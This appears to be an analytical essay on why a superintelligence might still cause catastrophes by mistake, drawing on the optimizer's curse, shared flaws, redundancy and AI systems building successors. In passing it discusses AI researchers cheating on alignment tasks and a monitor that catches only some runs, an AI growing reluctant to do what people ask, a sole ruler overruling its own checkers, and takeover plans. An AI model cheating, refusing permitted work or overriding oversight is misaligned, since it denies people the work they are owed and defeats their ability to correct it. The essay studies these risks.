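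A superintelligence could make an enormous number of decisions. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects that people will eventually be able to build an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, each running at 100 times human speed. That would be about 125,000 times as much thinking as all 8 billion people do now. But thinking only adds to *n* if it leads to action, and some of those actions would replace human decisions. In the example, a superintelligence that took over people's 10,000 decisions and made no others would reduce the risk tenfold.

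The chance that an error becomes a catastrophe depends on how powerful the agent's technology is. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether a person or the system itself uses that power. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap ways to do catastrophic damage. Nielsen worries a lot about people who would follow such a recipe on purpose, but he also mentions scientists who accidentally made the mousepox virus far deadlier. An agent that explored new technology very quickly might have more accidents of this kind.

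### When copies share a flaw

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same system. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each run a power station, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting its station down by mistake in a severe storm.

If the copies err independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one station shuts down, but only about a one-in-10-million chance that ten or more do. If the errors instead come from a single flaw that all the copies share, the chance that any station shuts down is only 0.1%, but if one does, all 1,000 shut down together.

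For a given error rate, then, a shared flaw makes accidents rarer but larger. This lowers the risk of catastrophe if a single error is enough to cause one, but raises it if many errors must happen at once. A catastrophe here would probably take many errors, since a power grid can usually survive the loss of one station. Engineers would also get less warning, because the shared flaw might stay hidden for decades, whereas independent errors would show up in most storms and give them something to fix.

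### Whether an agent has to learn by failing

A forum essay from 2025 argues that even a superintelligence would make serious mistakes. An agent learns a skill by trying, failing and adjusting, so it will often fail when it first attempts something new. However capable it becomes, there will always be harder problems. What it learned from easier ones will carry over imperfectly, and because it can't judge its own limits exactly, it will sometimes attempt things it can't do.

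The essay argues that this makes superintelligence more dangerous, because an agent that could easily overpower humanity might also kill everyone by mishandling very advanced physics. People could not step in, because they would not recognise the mistake.

On this view, most of the danger comes from a small share of the agent's decisions. In the example above, suppose that 1,000 of the superintelligence's 10 million decisions involve technology that nobody has used before. If it errs on 1 in 100 of these, and 1 in 1,000 of those errors is catastrophic, these decisions alone carry about a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001). They would add only ten errors to the roughly 100 it makes elsewhere, so its average error rate would still be about 1 in 100,000.

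One reader replied that people rarely have to repeat every failure themselves, because they can learn from other people's failures through schools and books. The reader added that a very intelligent agent might work out many new skills from what humanity has already written down. The author agreed that such knowledge reduces the number of failures, but said that most of it came from people trying things and recording what happened, and that no such record would exist for something radically new.

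Nielsen's essay partly supports both views. He notes that science depends on many facts that somebody has to observe, some over long periods, so reasoning alone can't replace every experiment. But he also thinks robots could collect data much faster than people.

The essay is convincing about failure in general but less so about catastrophe. An agent can learn from failures that do no lasting harm, such as a broken prototype or a culture that dies in a sealed dish. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, but he repaired it, and nobody was hurt because nothing dangerous depended on it. The argument about catastrophe holds only if some technologies have small failures that don't reveal how the large ones happen. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test found one such technology when they tried a new fuel, but we don't know how many others a superintelligence would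 encounter.

### Choosing the best of many options

An agent can also underestimate a danger because of the way it chooses. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if its estimates are unbiased. This is because the option it picks tends to be one whose value it has overestimated.

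*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives everyday examples. The checkout queue you choose tends to be slower than you expected, and second dates tend to be less exciting than first ones. You chose the queue because it looked fast, and it may have looked faster than it was.

The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's expected overestimate is the expected value of the largest error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for *n* options, in standard deviations:

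(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

The same thing happens when an agent looks for the safest plan. Suppose one standard deviation of error makes its estimate of a risk too high or too low by a factor of three, and it picks the safest-looking of many equally risky plans. The last column shows how much it will typically underestimate the risk of the plan it picks.

| Number of options | Expected overestimate of the winner | Underestimate of the risk |
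|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | about 5 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | about 35 times |
| 1 million | 4.9 standard deviations | about 210 times |

A superintelligence could consider far more plans than any person, and comparing more plans tends to increase how much the chooser overrates the one that looks best. But going from ten plans to a million only roughly triples the overestimate. If a superintelligence's individual estimates were more than 3.2 times as accurate as a person's, it would overrate its favourite of a million plans by less than a person would overrate their favourite of ten.

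The curse also weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options in a correction to their paper. The gap is the difference in true value between each option and the next best, measured in standard deviations of estimation error.

| Gap between options | Expected overestimate | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
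| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

They published the correction because a consultant had noticed a mistake in their simulation. The original paper put the overestimate at only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so these experts on overoptimistic estimates had understated the problem.

### When the curse leads to a worse decision

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse affects the estimate and doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If all the plans really are equally good, it makes no difference which one the agent picks.

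But it does matter when the agent could also do nothing. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, that each of 1,000 plans is actually worth −1, and that the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 2.2, so the agent will carry it out and do harm. An agent that considers many plans will usually find one that looks better than doing nothing, even if all of them are worse.

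The curse also leads an agent to favour options it knows little about. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so someone who trusts the labels picks the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

The blogger titotal simulated a similar choice between charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The estimates for half the charities had errors four times as large as the others', though these charities were no better on average. The charity with the highest estimate was one of these uncertain ones 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the uncertain charities saved almost twice as many lives. An untried technology is like one of these charities, because an agent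 has little evidence to correct an overoptimistic estimate of its benefits.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the agent expected before it analysed that option:

final estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

The weight α depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options:

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

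In titotal's example, the true benefits have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the prior is zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, α is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives falls to 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, α is 0.2 and the same estimate falls to 50. In the simulation, this correction led to the right choice between the two kinds of charity about 75% of the time.

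A superintelligence would certainly know this formula, but to use it, it would also have to know how large its own errors were. If it believed its errors had a standard deviation of 50 when the true figure was 200, it would expect to save 200 lives instead of 50. It would also need to know how widely the true values vary. titotal observes that people rarely have good data on either quantity except where uncertainty is already low.

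Readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* disagreed about whether a superintelligence would have less trouble than people in judging how far to trust its own reasoning. One hoped it would. Another thought the problem would be about as serious for a superintelligence, because the universe is always more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't model itself completely.

The first reader seems right about familiar decisions, where an agent can compare thousands of past estimates with what happened. The second has a better case for new kinds of decisions, which have no such record. The correction also doesn't fix an error that affects every estimate equally. Such an error doesn't change how the plans rank, but it can make all of them look better than doing nothing.

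### How a superintelligence could avoid accidents

An agent that expects to make mistakes can take precautions, and a superintelligence could take several that people can't. One of the essay's critics thinks mistakes would almost disappear above a certain level of intelligence, because the agent could simulate the world. It would fit a simulation of atoms to the evidence, use that to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, and continue up to cells, people and societies. All atoms of one kind follow the same rules, so the simulation would have far fewer numbers to estimate than its size suggests, and it should work better in new situations than a model fitted directly to past events.

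Simulation is probably the best reason to expect fewer accidents, because it would let the agent fail many times without harming anyone. But the simulation would share any gap in the agent's knowledge of physics, and a small error in its model of molecules could grow at each higher level. The critic also admits that the agent could not simulate an even smarter superintelligence, because a working simulation of that superintelligence would itself be a superintelligence smarter than the agent.

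Redundancy helps too. Suppose an agent errs on 1 decision in 1,000, and a second agent with the same error rate checks each decision. If their errors are independent, both will fail about once in a million decisions. If 5% of their errors come from shared flaws, both will fail about once in 20,000. Adding more checkers then makes almost no difference, because they would have the same flaws. A superintelligence could try to avoid this by building checkers that work in different ways, although they might still learn from the same data.

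A superintelligence could also take more care with irreversible actions than with reversible ones. A cautious agent would test a new organism in a sealed laboratory before releasing it on an island. If the test catches 90% of dangerous mistakes, the chance that a mistake becomes a catastrophe falls by a factor of ten. Similarly, a commenter on the optimiser's curse suggests that when planning, an agent should look hardest for faults in whichever plan looks best, then penalise any uncertainty that remains. This addresses the curse directly, because the plan that looks best is the most likely to have been overrated.

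The agent can also decline to act. If it refused nine out of ten of the decisions about untried technology in the earlier example, their combined risk would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The essay's author thinks that an AI that knew it could make self-destructive mistakes might well become reluctant to do some of what people ask.

Caution and refusal can also do harm. An agent can avoid every mistaken action only by never acting, and one that refuses to release a new vaccine may let people die of the disease. Caution also depends on recognising which decisions are dangerous, a skill the agent would lack, according to the essay. But recognising that nobody has tried something before takes less skill than predicting what will happen, so caution can still help.

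### Whether an error-prone system could be dangerous

An older forum argument is more reassuring. On this view, a system no better than humans at preventing errors could not threaten humanity's existence. To build a better one, people would first have to become dramatically better at preventing errors themselves, and by then they would not make the fatal mistake of building a dangerous system.

Other forum members rejected both steps. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can kill people without preventing any errors. Governments make plenty of mistakes but are still dangerous because they have more resources than the people they harm. Fallible humans have also built machines that detect certain kinds of errors better than they do. For example, a person who often makes mistakes in long division can build a calculator that doesn't.

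The argument is more plausible if the danger is a deliberate takeover, because a plan to defeat humanity has many steps and a clumsy agent might fail at one of them. But another of the essay's critics thinks a superintelligence could prepare 100 different plans with the equivalent of 1,000 years of thought, and would need only one to succeed. An accident requires even less competence, since an agent can release a pathogen by mistake without a working plan.

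### Powerful systems that are still unreliable

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different stages of development. The essay's critic was describing an extremely advanced superintelligence, and he agreed that an earlier one might be a good engineer but a bad strategist. The same model can describe both stages, again with invented numbers:

| | Decisions in a year | Error rate | Chance that an error becomes a catastrophe | Risk in a year |
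|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Powerful but unreliable AI | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| Mature superintelligence | 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In this example the middle stage is by far the most dangerous, because the AI is as error-prone as people but acts far more often and with more powerful technology. Bostrom could be right about the mature system and Torres about the systems that come before it. In that case, people would have to survive the middle stage to benefit from the last one.

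People may also become less careful during the middle stage. One reader of the essay expects millions of people to give AI systems access to their email and bank accounts, and to treat each year without a disaster as evidence that none will come. In the fictional scenario *Slopworld 2035*, a company's design bot regularly makes mistakes, and the company secretly hires underpaid workers to take over when customers become frustrated. The government has dropped almost every building rule except that a house must not fall down. This could happen without a superintelligence if customers and regulators accepted unreliable work.

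Some writers doubt that the last row describes anything real. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* considers superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. It predicts that people and organisations will keep most of the control over advanced AI, and that more and more human jobs will consist of exercising it. If that is right, people can limit how many decisions AI takes and how much damage an error can do. They would also have to keep doing so, because there would be no mature superintelligence to take over.

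A different problem for a mature superintelligence is how long it might last. A similar question came up in another forum discussion, where one person argued that humans with vastly enhanced abilities could make existential mistakes extremely rare. Another replied that they would still be human and therefore fallible, and doubted that they could hold the power to rearrange the solar system for millions of subjective years without making a catastrophic error.

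Whether a superintelligence would eventually cause a catastrophe depends on whether its yearly risk falls fast enough. At a constant risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a catastrophe has an even chance of happening within about 69,000 years and is nearly certain within a million. But if the agent halves its yearly risk every ten years, the total risk over all future time is only about 1 in 5,000. Doubt about its long-term safety is justified if it keeps taking on new problems as dangerous as the old ones. An agent that stopped doing so, or learned faster than the problems grew, could stay safe indefinitely.

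### AI systems that build their successors

In the middle stage, AI systems may do much of the work of designing their successors, and the stakes of that work are unusually high. A mistake could give a successor a goal that nobody intended. The successor would then be misaligned because of its builder's error.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if no AI tried to sabotage the research. Some alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. AIs doing this research could therefore produce a convincing safety case with a critical error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Everyone would then be confident that the next system was safe, which is worse than finding no solution, because researchers who know they have failed can stop.

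The risk could add up over generations. If each new system has a 2% chance of inheriting an undetected flaw of this kind, the chance that at least one of 20 generations does is about 33%. A more capable successor might find and repair an earlier mistake, which would lower this figure. But it would have little reason to repair its own goals if it already preferred them, much as Bostrom's AI with a bad decision theory might never see a reason to replace that theory.

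Some evidence suggests that AI systems can help correct flaws that people already understand. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that search for ways to do this in other models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with an automated audit covering ten kinds of failure. Giving the automated researchers a direction suggested by humans did not improve the results.

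The researchers also looked for cheating. Their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, about 2.4%, and none of the confirmed attempts led to a method that the AI reported as a success. But the monitor checks runs only after they finish, and the count leaves out any cheating it didn't detect.

The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because researchers have tests for known flaws and can measure progress on them. The paper lists unknown and rare failures as a remaining danger, since some have no tests and may look too minor in today's models for anyone to write one. The optimiser's curse also applies here, so an AI that tries 1,000 training methods and keeps the one with the best safety score will probably overrate that method's safety unless it retests the method on new cases.

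A mature superintelligence might be more patient about building its successor than companies are about building theirs. The critic who wrote about simulation points out that if the universe lasts another trillion years, building a smarter system 1,000 years earlier brings almost no benefit, so the superintelligence could spend those years making sure the new system was safe. This argument assumes that nobody else is about to build one first.

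### One ruling agent or many

A superintelligence that ruled alone could wait, run more tests and abandon dangerous projects without falling behind a rival. If several superintelligences competed, each might skip precautions, as rival states do, because any delay would give the others an advantage.

Competition can raise the risk even if every agent is careful. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one. A sole ruler would wrongly go ahead 5% of the time. If ten agents judge the project independently and any one of them can start it alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

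But if at least six of the ten must agree to the project, the chance that they wrongly approve it falls to about 3 in a million. Many agents can therefore be much safer than one if they can stop each other, and much more dangerous if they can't. Copies of one system would lose most of this protection.

A sole ruler would also have nobody outside its control to notice its errors. It could build independent checkers with the power to stop it, but only if it recognised that it needed them, and it could later overrule or replace them. If several agents had similar power, one agent's mistake might destroy only part of what humanity has, as long as the effects stayed local. An escaped pathogen, for example, would spread regardless of how many agents there were.
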